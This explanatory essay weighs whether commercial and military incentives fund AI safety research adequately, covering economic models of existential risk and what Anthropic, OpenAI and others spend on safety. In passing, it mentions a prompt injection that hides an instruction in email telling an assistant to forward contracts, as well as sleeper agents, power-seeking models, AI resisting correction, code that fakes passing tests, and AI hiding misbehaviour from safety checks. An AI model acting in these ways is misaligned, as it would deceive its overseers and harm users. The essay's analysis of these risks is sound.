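# Do market and military incentives fund AI safety research in proportion to the risks?

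## The question and the terms it depends on

AI safety research is work meant to make AI systems less likely to cause harm through accidents, misuse, or the pursuit of goals their makers did not intend. Companies and armed forces fund most work on advanced AI, and they have their own incentives to prevent failures. Economists, AI researchers and military analysts disagree about how much of the risk those incentives address. Some expect spending on AI capabilities to make AI safer as well. Others expect buyers to pay for protection against their own losses but not against the remaining risks.

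The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) mentions hundreds of billions of dollars in announced data-center investment. Armed forces spend far less on what they label AI. A report from Harvard's Belfer Center estimates this spending at $9.2 billion worldwide in 2023, double the 2022 figure, and forecasts $38.8 billion by 2028.

### The two claims

The optimistic claim is that safety research needs no separate funding, because developers can't sell capable AI systems without it. If a company buys an AI system to write its software and the system ignores instructions, invents facts or breaks the law, the company will pay less for it or switch to another. A developer that wants the company's money therefore has to pay for research into preventing those failures. The argument gets stronger as companies use AI for more important work, since a company will tolerate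 errors in a tool that drafts emails but not in one that runs its payroll.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue along these lines in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), writing that "poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense." Their main example is self-driving cars. Waymo, which has a reputation for caution, leads the field in safety. Cruise deployed its cars more aggressively, lost its license and fell behind. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety helped cause these outcomes, but they don't think markets suffice everywhere. Companies in American meatpacking, mining and steamboats cut corners for as long as they could make other people bear the consequences of poor safety, and social media companies have arguably done the same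 with their recommendation algorithms. Narayanan and Kapoor think regulation should fill such gaps.

Leopold Aschenbrenner makes a stronger commercial case in *Want to win the AGI race?* (2023). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that could do most of the intellectual work people do. Alignment is the task of getting a system to act as its makers or users intend. Aschenbrenner predicts that alignment could become the binding constraint on AGI, the one shortage that holds back everything else. He argues that boards, regulators, employees and the press would not let a company deploy a system that many experts thought had a 10% chance of destroying humanity. Even if the chance of such resistance were only 50%, a convincing solution would be worth a great deal of money. But he also thought developers were investing far too little in alignment at the time. His claim is about what would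 serve their interests, which may differ from what they do.

The military version comes from the political scientist Michael Horowitz, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), an article about AI and nuclear forces. "Militaries want their systems to work," Horowitz writes, and a system with large safety flaws does not work well. Armed forces put new equipment through test and evaluation, which checks that a system works and is safe before and during use. Commanders also dislike handing over control of weapons that could start a nuclear war. But Horowitz warns that people tend to overestimate how well a new technology works, and operators then trust the machine over their own judgment. He sees the greatest danger where enthusiasm leads an armed force to deploy algorithms whose reliability problems researchers have not yet solved.

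People who hold the opposing view accept that buyers want systems that work, but question whether buyers consider losses that fall on others. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, start from the standard economics of product safety, in which customers who know how safe a product is will pay more for a safer one, and a company that sells dangerous goods loses its reputation. These incentives work only if customers can judge the danger and are the ones it falls on. The three researchers, all then at OpenAI, doubt that AI meets either condition, because few customers can assess a complex model and many of its possible victims are not customers. They therefore expect companies to spend too little on preventing harm to other people. Their analysis assumes that companies care only about profit. They do not believe this, and call it a kind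 of worst case because most other motives, such as the wish not to hurt anyone, favor more care.

In the Australian Treasury lecture *The economics of human extinction* (2026), Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, says: "Capability spending yields private gains. Safety spending yields largely social gains." Leigh models the probability of extinction as rising with dangerous capability, *A*, and falling with defensive capacity, *D*. *A* includes more powerful and more autonomous models, while *D* includes alignment research, testing, monitoring and institutions willing to delay a release. A company that raises *A* can sell the result, but much of the benefit from raising *D* goes to its rivals and to people not yet born. Leigh objects to there being too much *A* for each unit of *D*, not to innovation itself.

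*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) disputes that armed forces will hold AI to their usual standards. It argues that the AI arms race has changed how much risk officials accept, and that this weakens long-established safety engineering rules that would deem many AI systems unfit for military use.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that markets fail when companies can leave others to bear the harm they cause, and Askell and colleagues accept that customers reward the safety they can see. The two camps differ over how much of the harm from AI falls on people other than the buyer and seller. It is also uncertain whether work that protects buyers protects anyone else.

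### Safety, capability and defensive research

Capability research aims to make AI systems do more, or work faster or more cheaply. Defensive research includes all safety research, plus work that protects people and institutions from harmful uses of AI. One example is using AI to find and repair software flaws before criminals find them. CSIS's *Who Pays?*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, shows that the models that can fix a software flaw, including Anthropic's Mythos, can also exploit it. All three definitions depend on the purpose of the work, and one project can serve two purposes.

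Training a language model to follow instructions, for example, is both capability research and safety research. A model that has learned only to predict text continues whatever a user types, and may answer a question with more questions. Developers train it further, often by having people compare pairs of answers and rewarding the model for the kind they prefer. This makes the model more useful and less likely to do something its user did not want. A commenter in *ceselder's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, says that no AI company wants its product to leak a user's personal information or to write code that contains the expected test results instead of a working program. Preventing either fault is alignment work that customers will pay for. However, a model that follows instructions is also more useful to a criminal, unless it has been trained to refuse harmful requests.

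Hardening a model against manipulation is another borderline case. Suppose a company lets an AI assistant read its email, and an attacker sends a message with a hidden instruction to forward the company's contracts to an outside address. A developer that trains the assistant to ignore such instructions prevents a misuse and also makes a product that businesses can buy. Now suppose a user tries to talk the model into explaining how to make a nerve agent. The training methods may be much the same, but the benefit goes to strangers, while the paying customer gets less help than he asked for.

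*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) calls this overlap "safety-capability entanglement". Some safety measures also advance capabilities, and others need advanced capabilities to work. *Discovering alignment windfalls reduces AI risk* separates work in which safety and commercial success go together from work that adds costs. Its examples of work that adds costs include detecting "sleeper agents", models that behave well in training and badly later, and preventing models from seeking power, since a power-seeking system may earn more in the short term. The overlap affects any measure of spending, because counting instruction training as safety work gives a much larger safety budget than counting it as capability work.

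### Three terms from economics

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who are not party to a transaction. Askell and colleagues use the example of faulty car brakes, which endanger both the driver, who bought the car, and pedestrians, who had no part in the purchase. Drivers want good brakes for their own safety, and pedestrians benefit too. But drivers have no such reason to pay for a softer hood, which helps only the person the car hits.

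A public good is something whose use by one person leaves no less for others, and from which nobody can easily exclude anyone. A street lamp lights the road for everyone who passes, and the household that paid for it cannot charge the neighbors. Each household may then wait for another to buy the lamp, and the street stays dark even though everyone on it would have paid a share. Blomquist and colleagues see the same pattern in AI safety, where a company pays the whole cost of a safety measure and captures only part of the benefit. Leigh writes this as an inequality. If *M* is effort spent on reducing the risk, then

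MSB(*M*) > MPB(*M*),

where MSB is the benefit to society of a little more effort and MPB is the benefit to whoever makes that effort. Safety research is not always a public good in the strict sense. Aschenbrenner raises the possibility that companies will keep valuable alignment techniques as trade secrets. Such a technique would resemble a journal behind a paywall: another reader would not use it up, but the owner can keep readers out.

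Marginal return is what one more unit of spending achieves, not the average over all spending so far. The first smoke alarm in a house may save a family, while the sixth adds almost nothing. Baker (2026), in *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design*, gives an example for AI in which a catastrophe has a probability of 100 in a million and each $40 million of safety spending cuts that probability to a tenth of its previous level. The first $40 million removes 90 chances in a million and the next removes only 9. The average is 49.5, which would badly mislead anyone deciding whether to spend more. A company that cares only for profit stops paying for safety when the next dollar would earn more elsewhere, and it counts only the part of the return that it receives itself.

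### What "in proportion" means

Whether safety research gets money in proportion to the risks depends on both the size of the total and how it is divided among the risks. Suppose, with invented figures, that the world spends $1 billion a year on safety research, of which $950 million goes to preventing wrong answers from chatbots and $50 million to preventing AI-assisted bioweapons. One critic might want the total raised to $10 billion, while another might accept the total but want to move half of it to preventing bioweapons. If customers pay for a great deal of safety research, but nearly all of it addresses failures they notice, the total might be adequate and the division poor.

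The two questions also need different tests. Economists have built a benchmark for the total from what people would pay to reduce their own risk of dying. The test for the division is marginal return, which means the money is well divided if moving a dollar from one risk to another would do no more good. A sensible division therefore need not match the size of the risks. A very large risk on which nobody knows how to do useful research may deserve less money, for now, than a smaller one with promising lines of work. A developer's safety share, the percentage of its research that goes to safety, doesn't settle either question, because a small share of a huge budget may be enough and a large share may all go to one problem.

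### Who bears the loss

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI by cause, into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as disruption of the labor market. Sorting by cause is useful for preventing harm, but sorting by who suffers is more useful for working out who will fund safety research.

| Who bears the loss | Examples | Who has a reason to pay for prevention |
|---|---|---|
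| The buyer | A coding agent deletes its owner's files; an assistant leaks its user's data | The buyer, through the price |
| Identifiable outsiders | A driverless car hits a pedestrian; a faulty risk score keeps a defendant in jail | The victims, and the company if they can make it pay |
| Everyone | An engineered pandemic; loss of human control over AI; the decline of trust in online information | Everyone a little, and nobody enough to act alone |

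The same cause can appear in every row. A malfunction may destroy a company's files, kill a pedestrian, or leave a whole society without control over a critical system. Some cases also fall between rows. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* studies a hypothetical AI-enabled attack that does $100 billion of damage. Causing that much damage would require a blackout of about a week for around 100 million people, which would be four orders of magnitude more disruptive than any cyberattack on a power grid so far. A court could in principle list the victims, but their losses would be so widespread that the case belongs closer to the last row than to the pedestrian's.

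"Everyone" includes the buyer and the developer, and Askell and colleagues point out that a company will not ignore a disaster that would harm itself or its customers. But it may still give that disaster too little weight, because it counts only its own share of the loss. People not yet born have even less influence, because they cannot sue a company, refuse to buy its products, or pay it today to prevent the disaster.

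When the buyer is a state, harms can also be sorted by whether they fall on the buyer, on outsiders, or on everyone. In 2003, operators of American Patriot missile batteries trusted a faulty identification of friend and foe, and the resulting friendly fire harmed the buyer's own side. Civilians near a target are outsiders who seldom have a say in what a foreign army buys. A nuclear war started by a false warning would harm everyone.

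## How much spending the risks would justify

When US government agencies decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost, they value each life saved at about $10 million. This "value of a statistical life" is based on what people would pay to reduce small risks of death. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) applies the same method to the chance that AI kills everyone, either because someone misuses it or because people lose control of it.

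### Jones's model

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, lets one representative person stand for the whole population. The person has an income *y*, spends *x* on mitigation (anything that lowers the risk) and consumes the rest, *c* = *y* − *x*. At the end of a period of perhaps ten years, a catastrophe happens with probability δ(*x*), which falls as *x* rises. If it doesn't happen, the person goes on to enjoy the rest of life, which has a value of *V*. The person therefore chooses *x* to maximize

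u(*c*) + (1 − δ(*x*)) β*V*,

where u(*c*) is the satisfaction from consumption and β discounts the future slightly. Future generations count for nothing in the basic version.

At the best level of spending, one more dollar does as much good in mitigation as in consumption. Economists call this the first-order condition:

u′(*c*) = −δ′(*x*) β*V*.

The left side is the satisfaction lost by consuming a dollar less. The right side is the amount by which that dollar lowers the risk, multiplied by the value of the life it protects. Multiplying both sides by *x*, dividing by u′(*c*)*c*, and writing *s* for the share of income that goes to mitigation gives

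*s*/(1 − *s*) = η × δ × β*V*/(u′(*c*)*c*).

The first term, η, is the effectiveness of spending, meaning the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The second is the risk itself, and the third is the value of remaining life, measured in years of consumption.

Jones first fills in the formula with numbers he considers low. He supposes that 1% more spending lowers the risk by 0.01% of its size, so that a risk of 1% becomes 0.9999%. A life worth $10 million is worth about 180 times the $56,000 that an average American consumes in a year. The product is

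0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%,

and because *s* is small, *s*/(1 − *s*) is almost the same as *s*. The best share is therefore about 1.8% of GDP.

This shortcut treats effectiveness as a fixed number, although each further dollar probably achieves less than the one before. Jones's full model accounts for these diminishing returns. In its baseline case, the risk is 1% and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that removable part, lowering the risk from 1% to 0.75%, as Jones's slides from August 2025 state. A second year's GDP would lower it to 0.625%. The table shows Jones's calculations of the best share of GDP to spend each year until the danger arrives.

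| Change from the baseline | Best share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger is 20 years away instead of 10 | 10.2% |
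| People also value one future generation | 29.5% |

Since nobody knows the true values, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn values, including a risk between 0% and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs and nearly always zero in the rest. A government has to choose a single amount without knowing which run describes the real world, and the best choice may differ from the 8.1% average.

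The best amount is zero when even the first dollar does less good in mitigation than in consumption. In Jones's approximation this happens when

ξ × *T* × WTP < 1.

Here ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would remove, *T* is the years until the danger arrives, and WTP (willingness to pay) is the largest fraction of a year's GDP that people would give up to eliminate the removable risk. At baseline, their product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. It drops below 1 if the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, or if mitigation is one-fifth as effective.

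### A check in dollars

Jones's calibrated percentages are hard to reconcile with valuing a life at $10 million. A year's GDP is about $85,000 per person. In the baseline case, spending all of it on AI safety lowers each person's risk of death by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth $25,000 at $10 million a life, much less than the $85,000 spent. Even the first dollar, which does the most good, produces only about 40 cents of benefit.

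The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. The model measures spending as a share of ten years' income but the value of life in single years of consumption, which makes each dollar look ten times as useful as it is. The mismatch enters the condition for zero spending through the factor *T*. Without *T*, the baseline product is 0.3 and the best amount to spend is zero. In consistent units, the best share is 15.8% for a risk of 10%, not 1%, and 8.3% for a risk of 5%. The simulation average is too high for the same reason. The 1.8% from the simple formula becomes a total for the decade, or 0.18% of GDP a year.

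But the baseline also assumes that money achieves little, since spending a whole year's output removes only a quarter of a percentage point of risk. A break-even calculation doesn't require assuming how risk falls as spending rises. Gilson (2026), in an interview with Jones for Stanford's business school, puts 1% of US GDP at more than $310 billion a year. The figure is slightly higher now, since the Bureau of Economic Analysis, in *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), reports annual growth rates of 2.2% and 4.3% for the second and third quarters. The lives of 340 million Americans, at $10 million each, are worth $3.4 quadrillion. Spending $310 billion therefore breaks even if it lowers the chance of everyone dying by about 1 in 11,000. For example, it would have to reduce a 1% risk from 110 in 11,000 to 109 in 11,000.

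That is a low threshold for spending $310 billion, so anyone who accepts a 1% risk and thinks the money would help can easily justify large sums. In his slides, Jones calls it straightforward to justify $100 billion a year, for which the break-even is 1 in 34,000.

### What Covid-19 and asteroids show

Jones opens his paper by comparing AI to Covid-19, which posed a mortality risk of roughly 0.3% to Americans. They gave up about 4% of GDP in response, mainly by staying home and doing less business. Many experts think the danger from AI is at least as large, so a similar sacrifice might be reasonable.

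The pandemic shows that people will accept a large economic loss to avoid a risk of death of this size, but, as Jones says, it doesn't show that 4% was the right amount. An earlier model by Jones, Robert Hall and Peter Klenow estimated that people would be willing to give up 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic, for a mortality rate of 0.44%. The pandemic also doesn't show how much each dollar spent on AI safety would reduce the risk, and no known AI safety measure is as dependable as staying home was against Covid-19.

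The two cases also differ in who benefits. In *Existential AI risk*, a comment on Jones's paper, Chevalier (2025) points out that people who stayed home protected themselves first, and that a government paying for vaccines could give them to its own citizens first. Work that prevents extinction protects every country, including those that contribute nothing. The pandemic is therefore weak evidence of what people give up when most of the benefit goes to others, though it is good evidence of what they give up to protect themselves.

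Judith Chevalier looks instead at asteroid defense, which also addresses a planetary danger and has shared benefits. By a rough calculation, the United States spent about $3 billion to lower the chance of an asteroid wiping out its population by 1.2 in 100,000 over ten years. For a population of 340 million, that implies a value of about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses for the same period. Europe spends about half as much per person as the United States, and other countries spend almost nothing.

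The calculation depends on a guess that the American program halved the risk. If the calculation is roughly right, voters may care less about extinction than about the same number of separate deaths, or they may find tiny probabilities hard to judge. Countries may also be waiting for one another to pay. Indifference is probably not the main reason for the low spending, since only 9% of Americans in a 2023 survey that Chevalier cites thought NASA should stay out of asteroid defense. Chevalier agrees with Jones that society should invest significantly in reducing the risk from AI, and low spending on asteroids doesn't prove that low spending is right. But it does suggest that governments won't spend as much as Jones's figures just because the arithmetic supports it.

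### Why strict proportion is the wrong test

The effectiveness of mitigation changes with the amount already spent and differs from one danger to another. Jones's formula therefore doesn't justify doubling spending whenever the risk doubles, as it would if effectiveness were constant. In Jones's results, the best share to spend falls when mitigation works worse than at baseline, because the money reduces risk too little, and also when it works much better, because less money is needed.

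Jones's terms also give an exact form to the marginal-return test for dividing money among several risks. Suppose that risk *i* would cost society *L*ᵢ if it came about, and that its probability δᵢ(*x*ᵢ) falls with the amount *x*ᵢ spent on it. The division passes the test when

−δᵢ′(*x*ᵢ) *L*ᵢ = λ

for every risk that gets money, where λ is the loss that the last dollar prevents. A risk gets nothing if even its first dollar would prevent less than λ. When the total is right as well, λ equals 1, because the last dollar prevents exactly a dollar of loss. Written with the effectiveness term from Jones's formula, the condition becomes

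*x*ᵢ = ηᵢ δᵢ *L*ᵢ / λ.

The expected loss from a risk is δᵢ*L*ᵢ. Spending in proportion to expected loss is therefore correct only if ηᵢ is the same for every risk.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the two rules can differ. Catastrophe A has a probability of 100 in a million, and each $40 million spent on it cuts the remaining probability by 90%, as in Baker's example. Catastrophe B would do the same damage and has a probability of 1,000 in a million, but each $40 million removes only 5 in a million. The first $40 million should go to A, where it removes 90 in a million, and the second should too, because it removes 9. A third would remove only 0.9 from A, so it should go to B. The right division therefore depends on the size of the budget as well as on the risks. With $120 million, A gets twice as much as B, even though B is the larger risk. With $800 million, A still gets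 $80 million and B gets the other $720 million.

A company that cares only about profit applies the same test to its own losses. If it bears a share *k*ᵢ of the damage from risk *i*, it spends until −δᵢ′(*x*ᵢ) *k*ᵢ*L*ᵢ is equal across risks. A company that bore 5% of every kind of damage would spend too little in total but would divide the money correctly. A company that bears most of the damage from a customer's leaked files but almost none of the damage from a pandemic spends too little in total and also divides the money incorrectly.

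### What people would pay to remove the risk entirely

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, a paper first circulated in 2025, estimate the most that people would pay for complete safety. "P(doom)" is shorthand for the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster. Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner build it from four probabilities: that AI able to outperform people at all economically valuable work arrives (*p*₁), that it takes over the main decisions from humans (*p*₂), that its goals conflict with human welfare from the start (*p*₃), and that, if its goals start out well, it resists correction when they later prove flawed (*p*₄). Together these give

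p(doom) = *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄.

The economists imagine a planner who acts for all of humanity. In their central case, the economy grows by 30% a year after a takeover that goes well, compared with 1.75% if humans stay in charge, and the planner discounts the future at 3% a year. The planner would give up 87.5% of all consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. If *p*₃ and *p*₄ are 1% each, the planner would give up 25%, and this share stays above 10% for every combination of growth and discounting the economists try.

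These figures are so large partly because extinction would mean losing a future of extraordinary wealth. They also depend on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Growiec and Prettner use a slow rate for these estimates and call the results a lower bound. At that rate, the same planner would accept a 45% chance of immediate extinction in exchange for the chance of 30% growth. At the somewhat faster rate they consider realistic, the planner would accept no more than 0.28%. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that the results are extremely sensitive to this choice, and that economists have little basis for applying a measure of individual caution to the survival of the species.

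The bigger limitation for setting a budget is that Growiec and Prettner's model assumes the danger disappears once the planner pays. Someone who would give up most of their income for a certain cure shouldn't necessarily give the same sum to a laboratory that may find nothing. Growiec and Prettner conclude that underinvestment in safety research is "colossal," but their estimate shows only that success would be worth a lot. Setting a research budget also requires knowing how much risk the research would remove.

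### How large is the risk?

Jones uses a baseline risk of 1% partly because researchers' estimates are higher. He cites a survey of more than 2,500 people who had published at leading AI venues, whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, questions that evidence in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* He lists several biases that could distort the answers, including overconfidence and question framing. He also quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of a leading association of AI researchers, who objected that many of the questions are written from the perspective of people already worried about existential risk.

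Individual estimates vary even more, from above 95% (the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky) to below 0.01% (the computer scientist Yann LeCun) in a list by Growiec and Prettner, which also includes a group of practiced forecasters at 0.38%. Users of the prediction site Metaculus put the chance that AI causes extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at about 3%, though forecasters face no penalty for underestimating the risk of a disaster if nobody would be left to score their predictions. Most of these numbers are guesses about the whole century, while Jones's baseline covers a decade or two. The difference matters because a 3% risk by 2100 would support less spending now than a 3% risk by 2036.

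People who put the risk near zero are right that their view doesn't justify large budgets. If the risk is 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000, spending $310 billion would break even only if it removed about nine-tenths of the risk in a single year, which no one could promise. A smaller program is easier to defend, because spending $1 billion would break even if it lowered the risk by 1 in 3.4 million, or about 0.3% of it. Someone who accepts LeCun's number can therefore consistently oppose a national mobilization while supporting a research field.

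Growiec and Prettner overstate what follows from LeCun's view when they suggest that even it would justify giving up at least 10% of consumption. The 10% comes from assuming that *p*₃ and *p*₄ are 1% each, a risk of about 2% once AI has taken over. In their illustration of LeCun's position, the chance that such AI arrives and takes over is only 0.5%, so the total risk is 200 times smaller.

Some sceptics doubt only one route to disaster. In *I think we will be ok*, the economist Joshua Gans disputes the argument that a superintelligent system would kill people to protect itself. He argues that people have no reason to threaten a system that makes them rich, so the system would have no reason to fear them. This is a fair reply to the self-defense argument, but it doesn't address Growiec and Prettner's concern that an AI with different goals might compete with people for energy and materials,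 which requires no fear on either side. Gans also thinks that malicious people will be able to do serious harm with AI well before a superintelligent system exists, and that this deserves more attention. Jones's risk figure already includes misuse, so a reader persuaded by Gans would lower part of that figure and move money toward preventing misuse.

Doubt about the probabilities can be a reason to spend more. Lashkari notes that a cautious decision-maker who can't settle on one probability may plan for the worst plausible one. He also notes that the decision can be made in stages, because people will learn more about the danger as they adopt the technology. This favors work that improves the estimates early, while there is still time to act on them.

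### What the money would buy

Jones has no data behind his assumption that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. He acknowledges the uncertainty by trying values from 0 to 99%, but this leaves the most important number open. His model also assumes that spending never increases the risk. A commenter on the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* ("OOMs" are orders of magnitude, or factors of ten) doubts this. The commenter says that people who work on reducing the risk often accuse one another of increasing it, and that $100 billion a year might leave the world worse off than no money at all. The objection is strongest against a sudden increase, since a small field can use only so much money at once.

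"Mitigation" also covers much more than research. Most of the 4% of GDP lost to Covid-19 was lost because people did less business, and the equivalent for AI would be income lost by building it more slowly. Jones's slides list possible strategies that include slowing down and concentrating on narrower systems, such as those for medical research. Lashkari doubts that one can separate mitigation from the pace of development, since most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how companies build AI. Gans says that the only known way to deal with superintelligence is to curtail progress dramatically, which he thinks won't happen because AI is too valuable. If most of the reduction in risk comes from slower development, a country could give up 1% of its GDP to reduce the risk while spending very little on safety research.

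Readers who cite Jones to show that safety research is underfunded often skip this step. In a forum post, Impatient_Longtermist (2025) compares Jones's range of 1–8% of US GDP with an estimate of just over $100 million for worldwide spending on AI safety in 2024, and concludes that the United States alone should spend 3,000 to 15,000 times more. Jones's range includes every kind of mitigation and has the same problem with units, while the estimate of current spending depends on how much of companies' own work counts as safety research.

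Another commenter on the post points out that some charities save a life in poor countries for about $5,000, roughly 2,000 times less than the $10 million in Jones's calculation. This comparison extends the test of equal marginal returns beyond AI, and a donor who values all lives equally should take it seriously. Impatient_Longtermist replies that Jones is addressing governments, which already use the $10 million figure when they protect their own citizens. For a government that uses that figure, $1 billion of safety research is worth funding if it prevents the equivalent of 100 expected deaths among its citizens, even if total spending never approaches 1% of GDP.

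## What AI companies spend on safety

The most direct measurement of a developer's safety research covers one company for one week. Between July 13 and July 20, 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used about 6% of its R&D compute for safety research. R&D compute is the computing power a developer uses for research and training, not to serve customers. Evidence about other companies is more limited, and includes a broken pledge by OpenAI and a newspaper column's rough count of staff.

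### Anthropic's measurement

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents three measures: how compute is divided, how much AI research AI itself performs, and how well people oversee AI agents. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the company picked compute partly because it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. Companies can log what their chips ran and for how long, but not how much of a researcher's thinking went to safety.

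IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the release, gives the counting rules. Anthropic excluded work that advanced both capabilities and safety from its count of safety research. It also excluded the compute for its safety classifiers, the separate models that screen requests and answers for misuse. For both reasons, the company calls 6% a conservative estimate. It put safety's share of the R&D work done by AI systems at about 12%.

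Anthropic adds that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so the percentage doesn't measure its whole safety effort. Training may occupy a huge number of chips for months, while testing whether a finished model lies under pressure only requires running it. If 30 of a company's 100 researchers work on safety, and each of the other 70 uses seven times as much compute as a safety researcher, then safety has 30% of the staff and about 6% of the compute.

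A single week is also a short sample, because training comes in bursts. If one large training run was using half of the R&D compute that week, stopping it and leaving its chips idle would have raised safety's share from 6% to 12% with no additional safety experiments. A larger run would have lowered the share. Anthropic describes its measures as prototypes, and it did the classification itself.

Safety research plausibly needs less compute, but that explains its low share only if safety researchers get the compute they ask for, and by several accounts those at OpenAI did not.

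### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems smarter than people. The company promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years." In May 2024 OpenAI disbanded the team, which then had about 25 members, and moved them to other work.

In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, a Fortune article by Jeremy Kahn (2024), half a dozen people familiar with OpenAI's Superalignment team said it never received anything close to 20% of the compute the company had secured by July 2023. The team got a much smaller amount through the ordinary budget, which the company revised every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra chips between budget meetings, but OpenAI's leaders routinely turned down the team's requests. The team published experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger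 one, but according to one source, the shortage of compute held back its more ambitious ideas.

Kahn's sources spoke anonymously, and OpenAI did not respond to his questions. But Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, complained publicly when he resigned that "sometimes we were struggling for compute." Five of the sources said the shortage got worse after the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, which Sutskever had supported, but another said the team had lacked compute from the start.

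The pledge's wording was ambiguous. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth. The pledge also covered only a share of the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis by Josh You for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI's compute spending grows about threefold a year. If its computing power grew at that rate, a fifth of the July 2023 amount would be about 7% of the total after one year, 2% after two and less than 1% after three.

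In April 2026 The New Yorker returned to the subject with an investigation, "Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?" Its reporters discuss it in *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz*, an episode of the Lawfare podcast (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026). daily.dev's summary of the investigation, *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*, reports that the team received 1–2% of compute. That share is consistent with the loosest reading of the pledge, in which most of the compute would arrive in the fourth year, but OpenAI dissolved the team before the first year was over.

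The 1–2% is one team's share, not OpenAI's total for safety. Other employees tested models before release and trained them to refuse dangerous requests. When Leike left, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company would put more weight on testing the models it was building than on theories about future ones. The 20% in more recent news about OpenAI isn't comparable to the 1–2%, because it is the extra compute that OpenAI's monitoring adds to the work it covers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (2026).

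The episode is still the best available evidence of how a voluntary commitment fares inside a company with other uses for its chips. OpenAI had called the work vital and had chosen to announce the 20% figure, but it had not said how to calculate it. Every quarter, the team had to compete for chips with products that would bring in money. Kahn's sources thought that only Sutskever had enough influence to win the team its share. A safety budget that depends on one executive's influence is fragile, whatever the company's leaders believe about the risk.

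### Counting staff

A headcount avoids one distortion in the compute figures, since a training run uses many chips but doesn't need many more people. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, a Bloomberg column from March 2026, Parmy Olson gives a self-described rough estimate that the people working to make AI safe "might fit on a single transatlantic flight," which suggests a few hundred. Olson likens the investment in safety roles to a rounding error beside the money spent making the systems more powerful.

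A few hundred people is a small workforce for a problem that many AI researchers consider a danger to everyone. This number is hard to compare with Anthropic's 6%, which is a share of compute. The headcount also depends on who counts as safety staff. An engineer who stops a coding agent from deleting files may have a product job title, and someone with a safety title may spend the day answering complaints about offensive images. Counting only researchers who study how to control future systems would exclude both.

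*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes headcount as one of several measures of how far AI is taking over AI research. It lists headcount among the easier measures for companies to track and for outsiders to estimate, but warns against relying on any single one. Headcount also becomes a worse guide to safety effort as AI does more of the research. Anthropic estimates that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Such a company could double its safety research by giving more compute to AI agents, without hiring anyone. It could also expand capability research in the same way, without changing the proportion of its staff who work on safety.

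Chan and colleagues also argue that safety research may be harder to automate than capability research, because progress in safety is harder to measure. An AI system that hides its misbehavior can make a safety method look successful when it isn't. If automation helps capability research more, spending a constant share on safety will produce less and less safety progress relative to new capabilities.

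### Other developers

Google DeepMind, Meta, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and the leading Chinese developers do not appear to have published a figure comparable to Anthropic's. OpenAI does not appear to have published one for the whole company either.

Outsiders can estimate how much compute some of these companies use in total. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta's superintelligence laboratory and SpaceXAI, covering both R&D and inference (running finished models). It doesn't include any Chinese developer. These estimates don't show how much of the total goes to safety, so they aren't enough to calculate safety's share.

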